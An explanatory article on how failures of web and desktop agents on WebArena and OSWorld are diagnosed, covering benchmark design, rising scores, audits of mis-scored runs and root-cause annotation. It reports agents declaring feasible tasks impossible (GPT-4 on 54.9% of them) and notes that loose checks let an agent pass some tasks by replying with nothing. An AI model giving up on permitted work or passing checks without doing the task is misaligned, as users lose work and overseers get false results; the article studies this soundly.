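# Error analyses of web and desktop agents on WebArena and OSWorld

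## How web and desktop agents work and what the two benchmarks record

Web and desktop agents are AI systems that carry out written instructions by operating a browser or a whole computer, with the screen, mouse and keyboard that a person would use. A large language model, often one that can also read images, makes the decisions. Researchers measure how well these agents work with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a script that checks whether an attempt succeeded. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses working copies of websites, and *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a full desktop computer.

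A benchmark score counts successes but does not explain failures. Error analysis examines each failed run (a run is one attempt at one task) to find out what went wrong, because the cause determines the fix. Dong (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, gives the example of an agent that makes keyboard mistakes and one that clicks imprecisely. They need different fixes, but a check of the finished work cannot tell them apart. Distinguishing an agent that misread the screen from one that gave up part of its task is even harder.

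### The loop an agent runs

A run repeats one cycle. The agent receives an observation, which is a picture of the screen, a text version of it, or both. From this it forms a believed state: what it takes to be true of the page or desktop at that moment. It then settles on a subgoal, an intermediate condition that must hold for the task to be complete, and performs an action that should bring the subgoal closer. A new observation shows the result, and the cycle starts again. ("Believed state" is an analyst's term. It covers what the agent's written reasoning and its actions imply about the screen, and says nothing about whether a language model has beliefs in the human sense.)

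Xie and colleagues model the cycle as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*(*t*). The agent gets an observation *o*(*t*), which reveals only part of that state, and picks an action *a*(*t*). A transition function *T* then produces the next state, *s*(*t*+1) = *T*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)), and the agent gets a new observation. A reward function scores the run from 0 to 1. The model does not include the agent's believed state. The environment holds the true state and supplies the observation, but anyone diagnosing the run has to infer how the agent interpreted that observation.

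Suppose the instruction is to order coffee filters and have them sent to the office. The shop has home and office addresses saved, and checkout defaults to home. The task has three subgoals: the filters are in the cart, the office is the delivery address, and the order has gone through.

The agent can fail at any step of this cycle. The address list may be below the part of the page that the screenshot covers, so the agent never receives the information it needs. If the list is visible with home ticked, the agent may still believe that the office is ticked. This is a misread state, also called a perception error, in which the believed state contradicts what the observation showed. The agent may also read the page correctly, know the parcel will go to the house, and place the order anyway. It has then abandoned a subgoal, meaning that it has stopped pursuing a condition that is unmet and that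 it does not believe to be met. Or it may decide to tick the office but click slightly too low and open the form for a new address. This is a grounding error, in which the agent intends the right target but acts on the wrong place or element. Finally, the agent may click the right address while the page is slow to refresh, then press "Place order" without checking the result.

Goal drift is more gradual. The agent moves away from the assigned task toward another aim. For instance, an agent asked to buy filters might follow a discount on mugs, compare mugs for ten steps, and end up looking for bargains with no filters in the cart. An analyst may not be able to identify a single step at which the goal changed.

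All of this also depends on how much of its history the agent can see. The baseline agents of Zhou and colleagues worked from the instruction, the current page and their previous action. Xie and colleagues supplied the three most recent observations and actions. If an agent with such a short memory ticked the office address ten steps ago, it has no direct evidence of having done so unless the current page or its own notes show it.

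### What the agent sees, and what the format hides

In WebArena, an observation consists of the page's address, the list of open tabs, and the content of the active tab. The content can be raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a text list of the page's elements with their roles (link, button, text box), their text and some of their properties. The tree is much shorter than the HTML, and WebArena can put a number in front of each element. To click the "Add to Cart" button, an agent then writes a command to click element 1582, for example. Because the command doesn't use coordinates, the agent can't miss by a few pixels, though it can still choose the wrong number.

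The tree drops most visual information, such as colour and the content of pictures. Xie and colleagues found that the raw desktop tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they filtered it and kept only each remaining element's tag, name, text, position and size. About 6,000 tokens were then enough for roughly nine observations in ten. But the resulting table has no column for whether a box is ticked, so in the coffee example an agent could get the address wrong even if it read the table correctly. Some desktop programs do not supply a usable tree at all.

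A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, but the agent must read small print and estimate which pixel to click, and it can't see anything further down the page or behind another window. Xie and colleagues tried smaller screenshots on a tenth of their tasks and found that agents given only screenshots succeeded less often as the resolution fell.

Xie and colleagues' remaining format, Set-of-Marks, draws a numbered box around each element on the screenshot and lets the agent give a number instead of a coordinate. The boxes come from the filtered tree, so an element missing from the tree gets no number. Every cell in a spreadsheet is an element, so the screenshot fills with boxes, and they suspect that this clutter cancels the benefit. Some operations also need an exact point on the screen, which a box number cannot specify.

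No observation format was best for every model. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, completed 5.26% of OSWorld tasks from screenshots alone, 12.17% with the accessibility tree added and 11.77% with numbered marks. Google's Gemini Pro Vision did worse with the extra information, falling from 5.80% to 3.48% with the tree and 1.06% with the marks. Both models are weak by present standards, and the exact figures matter less than the opposite effects. An analyst who suspects that an agent misread the screen should therefore check the observation in the format the agent received, because an error that looks obvious in a screenshot may not be obvious in a text list.

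### WebArena

WebArena runs on websites that researchers host themselves. The sites are an online shop with about 90,000 products, a Reddit-style discussion forum, a copy of the software-development site GitLab, and the management side of an online store. WebArena also includes a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and an offline Wikipedia. Hosting the sites locally keeps their content fixed and lets researchers restore the starting state after a run changes something.

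WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create an account on one site identical to my account on another", with different details filled in each time. Depending on the task, the agent must find information, reach a particular page, or change the site's content or settings. Later studies often use WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks.

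If a task calls for an answer, a script compares the agent's answer with a reference. Some tasks require an exact match, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. Others only require the answer to contain certain items, such as a customer's name and email address. For others, a language model judges whether the answer means the same as the reference. If a task calls for changing something, a program inspects the site afterward, mostly ignoring the steps the agent took. For example, when the agent is told to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program fetches the newest post, checks that it is in the New York section, and looks for the required words.

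Zhou and colleagues allowed at most 30 actions per run, a limit known as the step budget. They also stopped a run when the agent repeated the same action more than three times on the same observation, or produced three invalid actions in a row.

WebArena includes some impossible tasks, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not publish, for which the correct answer is "N/A". Zhou and colleagues therefore told their agents to stop if a task seemed impossible, but GPT-4 then declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Deleting that instruction raised its overall success rate from 11.70% to 14.41%. Many of those runs would have looked like a lack of persistence in the model, although the instruction was a large part of the cause.

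### OSWorld

OSWorld gives the agent a real operating system inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can reset. Its 369 main tasks run on the Linux system Ubuntu and involve the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the Thunderbird mail program, the image editor GIMP, the media player VLC and the code editor VS Code. About a quarter of the tasks (101) need more than one program. Many tasks begin partway through a piece of work, with files open and windows arranged, because people tend to ask for help at that point.

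The agent acts by writing short Python scripts that move the mouse or press keys. It can also wait, declare the task done, or declare it infeasible. Thirty of the tasks are infeasible, usually because they require a feature that the software has dropped or never had, and an agent earns credit on them by declaring them infeasible. Here too, some agents gave up readily. Xie and colleagues found that Gemini Pro, working from screenshots, declared failure so readily that it earned undeserved credit on the infeasible tasks.

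When the run ends, one function retrieves the relevant part of the final state, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies, and another compares it with what the task required. If the task was to delete Amazon's cookies, the script checks whether any remain. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 such evaluation functions. Most runs score 1 or 0, though some tasks allow a fraction for partial success. The original experiments allowed 15 steps per run. Later scores may cover slightly fewer tasks, because XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the benchmark's official site, allows researchers to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive.

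### Scores from 2023 to autumn 2026

The first results were low on both benchmarks. On WebArena, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of tasks, while five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. On OSWorld, the best agent, GPT-4 with the accessibility tree, scored 12.24%, while students who had not used the software before scored 72.36%. OSWorld tasks also took people longer, with a median of 112 seconds per task compared with 35 seconds for a sample of WebArena tasks.

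Agents have since passed that human figure on OSWorld. In July 2025, the maintainers released a corrected version of the benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) put the leading system, CoACT-1, at 60.76%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on a successor benchmark with much longer tasks. R&D World (2026) compiled a table from the developers' own documents that lists Claude Mythos Preview at 85.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. In August, an agent from the Chinese company Shizai Intelligence took first place on the leaderboard with 90.2%, according to 赵's *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (2026).

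The newest figures, from September 2026, come mostly from stricter tests. For OSWorld-Pro, Dong divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Zeeb (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* that Claude Fable 5.1 fully completed 41.7% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0.

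These scores are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the step budgets both changed in 2025. In XLANG Lab's tests, OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it had. Still, the rise in scores means that a list of common errors from 2024 describes a different set of failures from a 2026 list, even where the categories have the same names. An agent that scores 12% fails more than 320 of the 369 tasks, many of them presumably for elementary reasons, while one that scores 83.5% fails about 60.

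### What a run leaves behind

The record of a run, which many papers call a trajectory, starts with the instruction and ends with the score. For each step in between, it contains the observation, the agent's stated reasoning and the action. XLANG Lab publishes the runs behind its verified OSWorld results so that others can study them.

Some records are incomplete. Zhou and colleagues tested some agents that wrote out their reasoning before each action and others that produced only the action, so records of the second group contain no reasoning. Screenshots can also be missing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) lists the omission of decisive visual evidence among the faults of published runs. These gaps are serious because actions are hard to interpret on their own. In one WebArena run, a GPT-4 agent repeatedly typed the search term "DMV area" into the same box. The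 actions alone would fit a broken search box or a page that had failed to load, but the observation shows that the term was already in the box and that the agent had overlooked it.

Two runs of the coffee order could leave the same action log, in which the agent adds the filters to the cart, goes to checkout and places the order. Both send the parcel to the house and score zero. One agent misread the home address as the office address, so by its reading all three subgoals were met. The other recognized that the address was wrong and ordered anyway, perhaps because changing it would have taken more steps. The first agent needs to read the page better, and a reminder to finish every part of the task would probably not help, since by its reading it had already done so. Only the checkout observation and whatever the agent wrote at that step can distinguish the two cases, and if the agent wrote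 nothing, the record may fit both explanations equally well.

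## Checking that a recorded failure is real

A score of zero usually means that the agent failed, but sometimes the checking script is wrong or the task was impossible. An analyst has to rule out both possibilities before looking for a cause. Otherwise, the analyst might wrongly conclude that the agent abandoned a subgoal when it had completed the task or when the subgoal was impossible to reach.

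Almost any run contains something that looks like a mistake to a reader who knows the run scored zero. Suppose the agent in the coffee example selects the office address and places the order, but the run scores zero because the shop stores the street as "Mill Rd." and the checking script looks for "Mill Road". An analyst who trusts the score will search the record for an error, and may notice that the agent never opened the order confirmation. The analyst would then count the run as a missed check, even though the agent ordered the filters to the right address.

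### False negatives, broken tasks and unclear cases

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a July 2026 audit of recorded failures by Zihan Dong, Zhiyuan Ma and colleagues, gives each run one of four labels. A genuine failure is a run that does not satisfy the task and that a human grader would also reject. An evaluator false negative is a run that completed the task but that the checker marked as failed. In one such WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the five posts, out of the top ten in the books forum, that recommended a single book, but it scored zero.

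A task is broken if the agent could not have completed it as set. The instruction may be infeasible, the reference answer may be out of date, or the environment may prevent completion. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage, but the system folder that should have held the reading was empty. Live websites can also block agents. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of questions about the open web, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

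OSWorld includes 30 tasks that are impossible by design. These tasks aren't broken, and a run that doesn't declare the task infeasible is a real failure.

The last label, unclear, is for runs whose records don't show whether the failure is real. If the coffee run's record stopped just after the agent pressed "Place order", an analyst without access to the shop's database could not tell whether the order had gone through.

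Whether a run counts as a failure sometimes depends on how much freedom the instruction gives the agent. One OSWorld task asks the agent to set Chrome's interface language to Korean, and human evaluators labelled it infeasible because Chrome showed no language selector. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that H Company's agent opened a terminal, changed the language with system commands and restarted Chrome. That run satisfies the instruction as written, but under the official label the agent should have reported failure. A grader who thinks the user meant the browser's own menus could still defend the label.

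### The audit of 150 recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues sampled published runs rather than running agents themselves. Each run had scored zero and included the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. The web runs came from *AgentRewardBench*, a collection that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) assembled to test methods of scoring web agents. The desktop runs came from three agents' published results on OSWorld-Verified. The team alternated between agents when sampling the web benchmarks and between application types when sampling OSWorld, so that no one agent or program would dominate. They used eight of the 158 sampled runs to calibrate the labels and audited the other 150.

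Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. Otherwise, a majority vote decided the label. The remaining 46 runs kept the label that both models gave, so nearly a third of the final labels came from the models alone.

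The audit found 122 genuine failures, 16 evaluator false negatives, seven broken tasks and five unclear cases. The false negatives and broken tasks make up 23 wrong verdicts out of 150, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Dong, Ma and colleagues calculated that interval with Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. The intervals in the table use the same formula, applied to their counts for each benchmark.

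| Benchmark | Runs | False negatives | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% | 10–29% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% | 10–42% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% | 5–32% |
| WorkArena (office tasks in ServiceNow's software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0–14% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% | 10–42% |

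The intervals are too wide to rank the benchmarks. On WebArena, one more wrong verdict would have raised the share of wrong verdicts by more than four percentage points. The overall figure also depends on the mix of benchmarks and on who labels the verdicts. On the 104 shared runs, each model or human group called between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

The kinds of error are more informative than the exact rates. All five WebArena false negatives were correct answers that failed a string match, and all eight on OSWorld were valid solutions that the state checkers were not written to accept. The only errors on AssistantBench were broken tasks, which fits its dependence on live websites.

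To find out how much the screenshots mattered, Dong, Ma and colleagues removed them and had the two models judge the runs again. GPT-5.5 changed 12 verdicts and detected eight false negatives, down from 14. Claude changed 13 verdicts and detected six, down from ten. An analyst who has only a text log is likely to miss some false negatives too.

### The WebArena-Lite audit

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, examined fewer agents but covered every task. They ran an agent built on GPT-5.5 through all 165 WebArena-Lite tasks in four settings, and human reviewers went through every recorded failure. In all four, the agent kept a structured memory. After each action it compared the result with what it had intended, then updated its notes on verified facts, progress and obstacles. In two of the settings it also received Guide Text, which described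 useful routes through the site, required fields and points to check, without giving the answer. The agent ran with and without Guide Text under a budget of 15 actions, and again under a budget of 25. (The team also tested a small Qwen model, but did not correct its scores by hand.)

The reviewers checked the evidence in a fixed order: the state of the website, screenshots from before and after each action, whether the actions had executed, the final answer, and last, the agent's own notes. They could use the notes to find the right step, but not to overrule what the site showed.

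Reviewers overturned a failure only if the record showed that the agent had met the request. They accepted an equivalent answer in another format, harmless extra text, items in a different order when the instruction didn't specify one, and a completed change that the final check had missed. They did not accept a half-finished form, an answer that no page supported, or a claim in the agent's memory that conflicted with the site. A second reviewer looked at ambiguous cases.

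Two tasks illustrate the difference. Task 35 asked for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent browsed successfully and found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, but it then repeatedly issued its closing command in an invalid format, and the system recorded an execution error. In task 149, the agent entered the right dates for a February sales report but stopped before running it. The agent had recorded substantial progress in its memory, but the report did not exist, and the reviewers kept the run marked as a failure. Asking whether the agent misread the page or gave up on a subgoal makes sense only for the second run.

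Across the four settings, the reviewers found 47 successes that the automatic checker had recorded as failures. In the best setting, with Guide Text and 25 actions, the checker had accepted 51 of the 165 runs and rejected 114. The reviewers overturned 12 of those rejections, which left 63 successes and 102 failures. About one in ten recorded failures was therefore false. In the other three settings, the proportion was between 8% and 11%.

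These 12 runs add 7.3 percentage points to the agent's score and make up 19% of the 63 tasks it completed, so the problem looks larger or smaller depending on the denominator.

Scoring errors can also create an effect that isn't there. Without Guide Text, the agent's automatic score fell from 49 tasks to 43 when its budget rose from 15 actions to 25. After correction, the scores were 58 and 57, so checker errors caused almost all of the apparent drop. Gan and colleagues also warn against comparing the two budgets directly, partly because the agent attempted each task only once per setting.

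Their rate of roughly one in ten is about half the WebArena figure from the 150-run audit, but that figure is based on five verdicts out of 23. The agents and task selection also differed.

### False passes and the effect of better agents

Both audits started from recorded failures, so they don't measure how many recorded successes were false. Correcting failures alone can only raise a score. Lù and colleagues measured both false failures and false successes by having experts label 1,302 web-agent runs from five benchmarks, then comparing those labels with rule-based scoring (the benchmarks' own scripted checks).

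Rule-based scoring had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that the experts did not judge about 16 in every 100 accepted runs successful. Its recall was 55.9%, meaning that the rules rejected about 44 in every 100 runs that the experts judged successful. On WebArena alone, precision was 79.0%. Lù and colleagues also found that the agents ranked in a different order under the experts' labels.

Rules can miss 44% of successes even when only 10% or 15% of recorded failures are false, because weak agents produce many genuine failures, which outnumber the missed successes. For example, if 30 of 100 runs succeed, then at the rates above the rules reject about 13 of the 30 and wrongly accept about three of the other 70. They record 80 failures, of which 13, or 16%, are false.

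If the agent improves so that 60 of the 100 runs succeed, and the rules stay just as likely to reject a good run or accept a bad one, they reject about 26 good runs and record about 65 failures in total. About 40% of the recorded failures are then false. The share rises because there are more successes to misjudge and fewer genuine failures. Unless the rules improve along with the agents, an analyst has to check verdicts more carefully as scores rise.

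Faults can also be concentrated among the tasks that look hardest. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of more tedious work on the same websites, reports a review of the 684 WebArena tasks outside the map site. Agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro had all failed the same 229 of them. About 134 of the 229 (58.5%) had problems. Of these, 75 contained annotation errors, including ambiguous instructions, and 59 had faulty evaluation. For example, some checks required an exact match although the instructions didn't tell the agent to return only the answer. An agent may fail a badly annotated task through its own mistake, so 58.5% is not the rate of false verdicts. Still, anyone who studies the tasks that no agent solves to find the limits of current models will include many faulty tasks.

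False passes distort an error analysis too, since they keep failures out of the sample. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), loose checks inflated WebArena results by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some checks looked only for the required words and ignored the rest of the answer. The language model that graded some answers accepted an empty reply when the reference answer was "N/A", so an agent could pass those tasks by doing nothing.

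The problem remains when a language model replaces the rules. Lù and colleagues found that an agent's own reasoning can mislead a model judge, which supports Gan and colleagues' decision to put the agent's notes last.

### Repairs to WebArena

Developers have sometimes corrected the tasks used to test their own agents. H Company corrected 71 WebArena tasks for *Surfer 2* and replaced literal string checks with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. One correction changed an expected count of 24 orders to 21, which would turn a right answer from a failure into a success. Another only fixed the spelling of "cancelled", so the 71 corrections do not amount to 71 wrong verdicts. Because a company has an interest in the results when it corrects its own agent's tasks, H Company also reported its score without the manual corrections, 67.4%.

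In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) made more extensive repairs. They audited all 812 tasks, clarified instructions and rewrote the checks. The new version reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent they evaluated.

The main change is that agents now answer in a structured form with separate fields for the kind of task, the outcome and the data. The checker converts dates, currencies and other common types to a standard form before comparing them. ServiceNow's guide to the project, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, gives the example of monthly order counts in which the agent writes "Jan" and "Feb" but spells out "March", all of which now match the reference.

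Other repairs change the wording of the question. In Task 10, the agent must give the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. One agent replied with a sentence that gave Buffalo-Niagara's street, town, county, state, postcode and country. Other agents used other formats, and the instruction didn't specify one. According to ServiceNow's change notes, the revised task requires the name, state and zip code. The sample answer in the new format lists two airports, so the agent's reply was apparently incomplete as well as awkwardly formatted, and a relaxed string match would not have made it correct.

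WebArena Verified also removes some false passes. The original checker could pass an agent that was supposed to retrieve data but only opened the right page or ran out of steps there. The new version requires the agent to report what kind of task it carried out and whether it succeeded, and it checks the traffic between the browser and the site to establish what happened. The status field also helps with diagnosis because it distinguishes an agent that reports success with a subgoal unmet from one that reports an error, although neither report proves what the agent believed about the page.

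The project also offers a subset of difficult tasks called Hard. It has 137 tasks according to the paper's abstract and 258 according to the guide, so a score on Hard should be reported with the version used.

### Repairs to OSWorld

OSWorld went through four rounds of checks and more than 400 hours of work on them before its release in 2024. Outside users still reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. A team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them for OSWorld-Verified, according to XLANG Lab.

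Many of the false negatives came from instructions with more than one reasonable result. In one task, the agent has to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, which are separated by an empty line. Selecting both paragraphs together also changes the empty line, while selecting them separately doesn't. Both results satisfy the instruction, but the original reference allowed only one. In another task, the agent has to join two data files, and the instruction doesn't specify what to do with their header rows. The maintainers decided to accept every valid way of joining the files.

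In other cases the task's creators had overlooked a solution. They had marked a request to customize VS Code's background as infeasible, but agents found extensions that could do it. For other tasks, the maintainers tightened the instruction, for example by restricting the agent to GIMP's built-in features.

The environment caused some failures. Speedtest.net removed the export function that one task needed. Another task's setup moved the cursor to the ninth line of a document, and if the word processor had not finished loading, the agent began from the wrong state. Website changes were especially damaging to the Chrome tasks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that they broke 13 of 46, lowering the score of an agent called UI-TARS on that section by 28 percentage points.

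XLANG Lab says that it mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions unchanged where it could, to keep scores comparable. Epoch AI, a research group that later reviewed the benchmark task by task, says the July 2025 release updated most of the instructions, and found that a further 10% had changed since then. Two failures on the same OSWorld task may therefore involve differently worded instructions, so an analyst needs the version that the agent received.

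Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks still had serious errors after the update. One checker requires a car rental to begin and end at noon, although the instruction gives only dates. The reference answer to a calculation task, 24.93, appears to be wrong; Epoch AI's reviewers got 25.27. Another checker is too lenient. When the instruction is to zoom out "a little bit" on a spreadsheet, it accepts any lower zoom level, even one that makes the text too small to read.

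Ten percent of the 361 tasks is about 36, and Claude Opus 4.8 failed roughly 60 in June 2026. If the errors in those 36 tasks had all remained until then, and each had made the agent fail, they would account for more than half of its failures. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the errors help agents and the maintainers have kept making corrections. But it could still be large enough to change which cause of failure appears most common.

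Newer benchmarks have similar faults. *Veritas* (2026) tested the checkers of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work whose hardest tasks current agents almost never complete. A language model read each checker's code and wrote candidate answers to expose its weaknesses, and researchers confirmed the faults by running the checkers. Of 82 tasks, 27 had a checker that accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. This method needs no agent runs, so a benchmark's maintainers can use it before anyone has recorded a failure.

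## Finding the first error that mattered

After confirming that a failure is real, an analyst has to find where it began. The last screen of a failed run often shows only a symptom, and the mistake behind it may lie dozens of steps earlier. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to complete a reimbursement form. At step 26, it misread a grade of B on a worksheet as an A. As a result, it applied the full allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered an inflated amount at step 83. An analyst who looked only at step 83 would record a wrong entry, or perhaps a failure to follow the allowance rules, and miss the misreading that caused it.

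The misreading at step 26 is the first causal error, or root cause, meaning the earliest mistake that led to the failure.

### Searching backward from the failure

The usual way to find the first causal error is to start at the end. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, set out a procedure for desktop agents that both their human annotators and their automatic debugger follow:

1. Fix the terminal failure: establish what is wrong at the end of the run.
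2. Walk back through the steps. At each one, compare the screens before and after the action with what the agent said it intended.
3. Decide whether the step adds a mistake of its own or only carries an earlier one forward.
4. Stop at the earliest step that adds a new mistake leading to the failure.

The same comparison helps distinguish the kinds of error. Reasoning that contradicts the screen suggests a misreading, while a click that misses its intended target suggests a grounding error.

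In this invented example, an agent has to email Dana the total travel costs for March, using an expenses sheet that covers the whole year. The correct total is 2,310.

| Step | Stated intention | Action | Screen afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the expenses sheet | Double-clicks the file | The sheet, with all rows |
| 2 | Show only travel costs | Opens the filter on the wrong column | A list of suppliers |
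| 3 | Use the category column instead | Closes the list and filters by "Travel" | Travel costs for the whole year |
| 4 | Tick March in the date filter | Clicks a box in the list of months | A tick beside May, and only May rows |
| 5 | Add up the March rows | Selects the amounts | A total of 1,840 |
| 6 | Write to Dana | Opens a new message | An empty message |
| 7 | Send the March total | Types "March travel: 1,840" and sends it | A confirmation |

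The terminal failure is the wrong figure in the message. At step 7 the agent sent the number it already had, so the mistake came earlier, and step 6 introduced no new one. At step 5 the agent added the rows correctly but missed a chance to notice that their dates were all in May. The wrong rows were already on the screen by then. At step 4 the agent meant to tick March but ticked May. The sheet had been correct until then, so the error began at this step.

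The analyst still has to check the earlier steps. The agent opened the wrong filter at step 2, but it corrected the mistake by closing the filter, and the error did not affect the result. The first causal error is the misplaced click at step 4, although the overlooked dates at step 5 are probably easier to spot.

The label for step 4 depends on what the agent wrote. If its reasoning shows that it misread "May" as "Mar", the same click is a perception error. If the agent wrote only "select the month", the screenshots are not enough to determine the label.

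An analyst tracing a failure backward also needs to know when to stop. In *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of agents that write software, annotators started from a failing test and kept asking which earlier decision had led to it. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error, or when the cause was unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. The second condition would apply to a desktop run that failed because a program crashed.

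### The causes of 204 failed OSWorld runs

Zhang and colleagues applied the backward search to 204 failed OSWorld runs. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 144 of them, with a budget of 50 steps, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. For each run, annotators recorded the root step, its category (one of five) and subtype (one of 30), the supporting evidence, what the agent should have done instead, and their confidence.

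| Category | Runs | Question for the analyst | Subtypes and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 110 | Did the agent choose, keep or revise the wrong plan? | Wrong breakdown of the task 23; inefficient or redundant strategy 21; misjudged progress 18; wrong parameter 15; ignored constraint 11; action that differs from the stated plan 9; misread result of an action 7; impossible plan 2; lost context 2; false memory 2; invalid action 0; failed self-correction 0; wrong explanation of a problem 0 |
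| Perception | 36 | Did the agent misunderstand what was visible? | Misunderstood meaning 14; overlooked information 11; misrecognized content 8; hallucinated content 2; information linked to the wrong element 1 |
| Grounding and interaction | 25 | Did the agent know what to do but use the wrong target or technique? | Wrong coordinates or element 21; wrong click, drag or typing method 4; hidden or disabled target 0; distraction 0 |
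| External | 13 | Did the environment, a tool or the benchmark block valid progress? | Faulty task or scoring 10; unexpected system behavior 1; step or resource limit 1; unstable environment 1; rendering fault 0; timing fault 0; tool failure 0 |
| Other | 20 | Does the failure fall outside the other categories? | Attempt at an impossible task 20 |

Reasoning and control accounts for 54% of the runs, perception for 18% and grounding for 12%. Eight of the 30 subtypes never occur.

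The written definitions distinguish perception errors fairly clearly from grounding errors, but not from reasoning errors. Misreading the screen that follows an action counts as a reasoning error, while seeing a screen correctly but misunderstanding what it means for the task counts as a perception error.

Zhao and colleagues instead give each error two labels, one for the stage at which it arose and one for its mechanism. Their annotators ask, for example, whether the agent misread a value or read it correctly and attached it to the wrong item, and whether a description was wrong from the start or became outdated after the screen changed. CUADebug's categories would not always distinguish these cases.

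In ten of the table's external cases, the task or its scoring was at fault rather than the agent. Checking the verdicts first would have removed those runs, and reasoning and control would then make up 57% of the remainder. The 20 "other" runs are all attempts at OSWorld tasks that are impossible by design. That label identifies the kind of task but doesn't explain why the agent failed to recognize that the task was impossible. The agent may have misread a menu or assumed that a feature must exist somewhere.

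Reasoning and control was the largest category for all three models, accounting for 76 of Claude's 144 failed runs, 15 of Gemini's 30 and 19 of Qwen's 30. The subtypes differed more between models. Qwen broke the task down wrongly in 11 of its 30 runs, compared with seven of Claude's 144. An inefficient strategy or misjudged progress was the root cause in 37 of Claude's runs but in only two of the 60 Gemini and Qwen runs. Grounding errors made up 8% of Claude's failures and 23% of Gemini's and Qwen's combined.

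The choice of tasks may explain some of this. About a third of Claude's failed runs involved several programs, compared with four of the 30 runs from each of the other models. Claude's runs also make up 71% of the sample, so the pooled percentages mostly describe Claude. It completed 203 of 361 OSWorld tasks (56%), well below mid-2026 scores.

### How far to trust the labels

Six trained researchers labelled the runs, two to each run. Before discussing a run, the two chose the same root step in 85.8% of runs, the same category in 94.6% and the same subtype in 85.8%. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a final label.

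Raw agreement can mislead because two people who both use one label very often will agree a lot by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the audit of 150 recorded failures, the two language models gave the same verdict on 92.7% of runs. But both called most runs genuine failures, and their kappa of 0.71 implies they would have agreed on about 75% by chance.

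Chance does not explain CUADebug's high agreement. If both annotators used each of the five categories about as often as it appears in the final labels, they would agree by chance on roughly 35% of runs, which puts kappa at about 0.92. The more serious problem is that the annotators were not fully independent, because they could read the automatic debugger's proposed diagnosis on screen before recording their own. Reading the same suggestion would likely make them agree more often.

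*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured how such a suggestion affects a simpler judgment, whether a run succeeded. Annotators first judged 106 web runs without seeing a machine's verdict, then reviewed their answers after seeing the verdict and its reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their judgments, and kappa between annotators and machine rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Nearly all the changes were from success to failure, after the machine's output showed annotators a fault they had missed. A suggestion can therefore improve labels, but annotators' later agreement with the machine does not independently confirm its verdicts.

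CUADebug's annotators did not just copy the proposals they were shown. The debugger's diagnoses match the final human labels on both subtype and step in fewer than one run in five. If the proposals were about as accurate, the annotators rejected or changed most of them.

In the 150-run audit, two language models judged the runs separately and agreed far less about causes. Dong, Ma and colleagues gave both models the same screenshots, reasoning and actions, and the same written codebook with nine specific causes of failure. The models' kappa on cause was 0.41, about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

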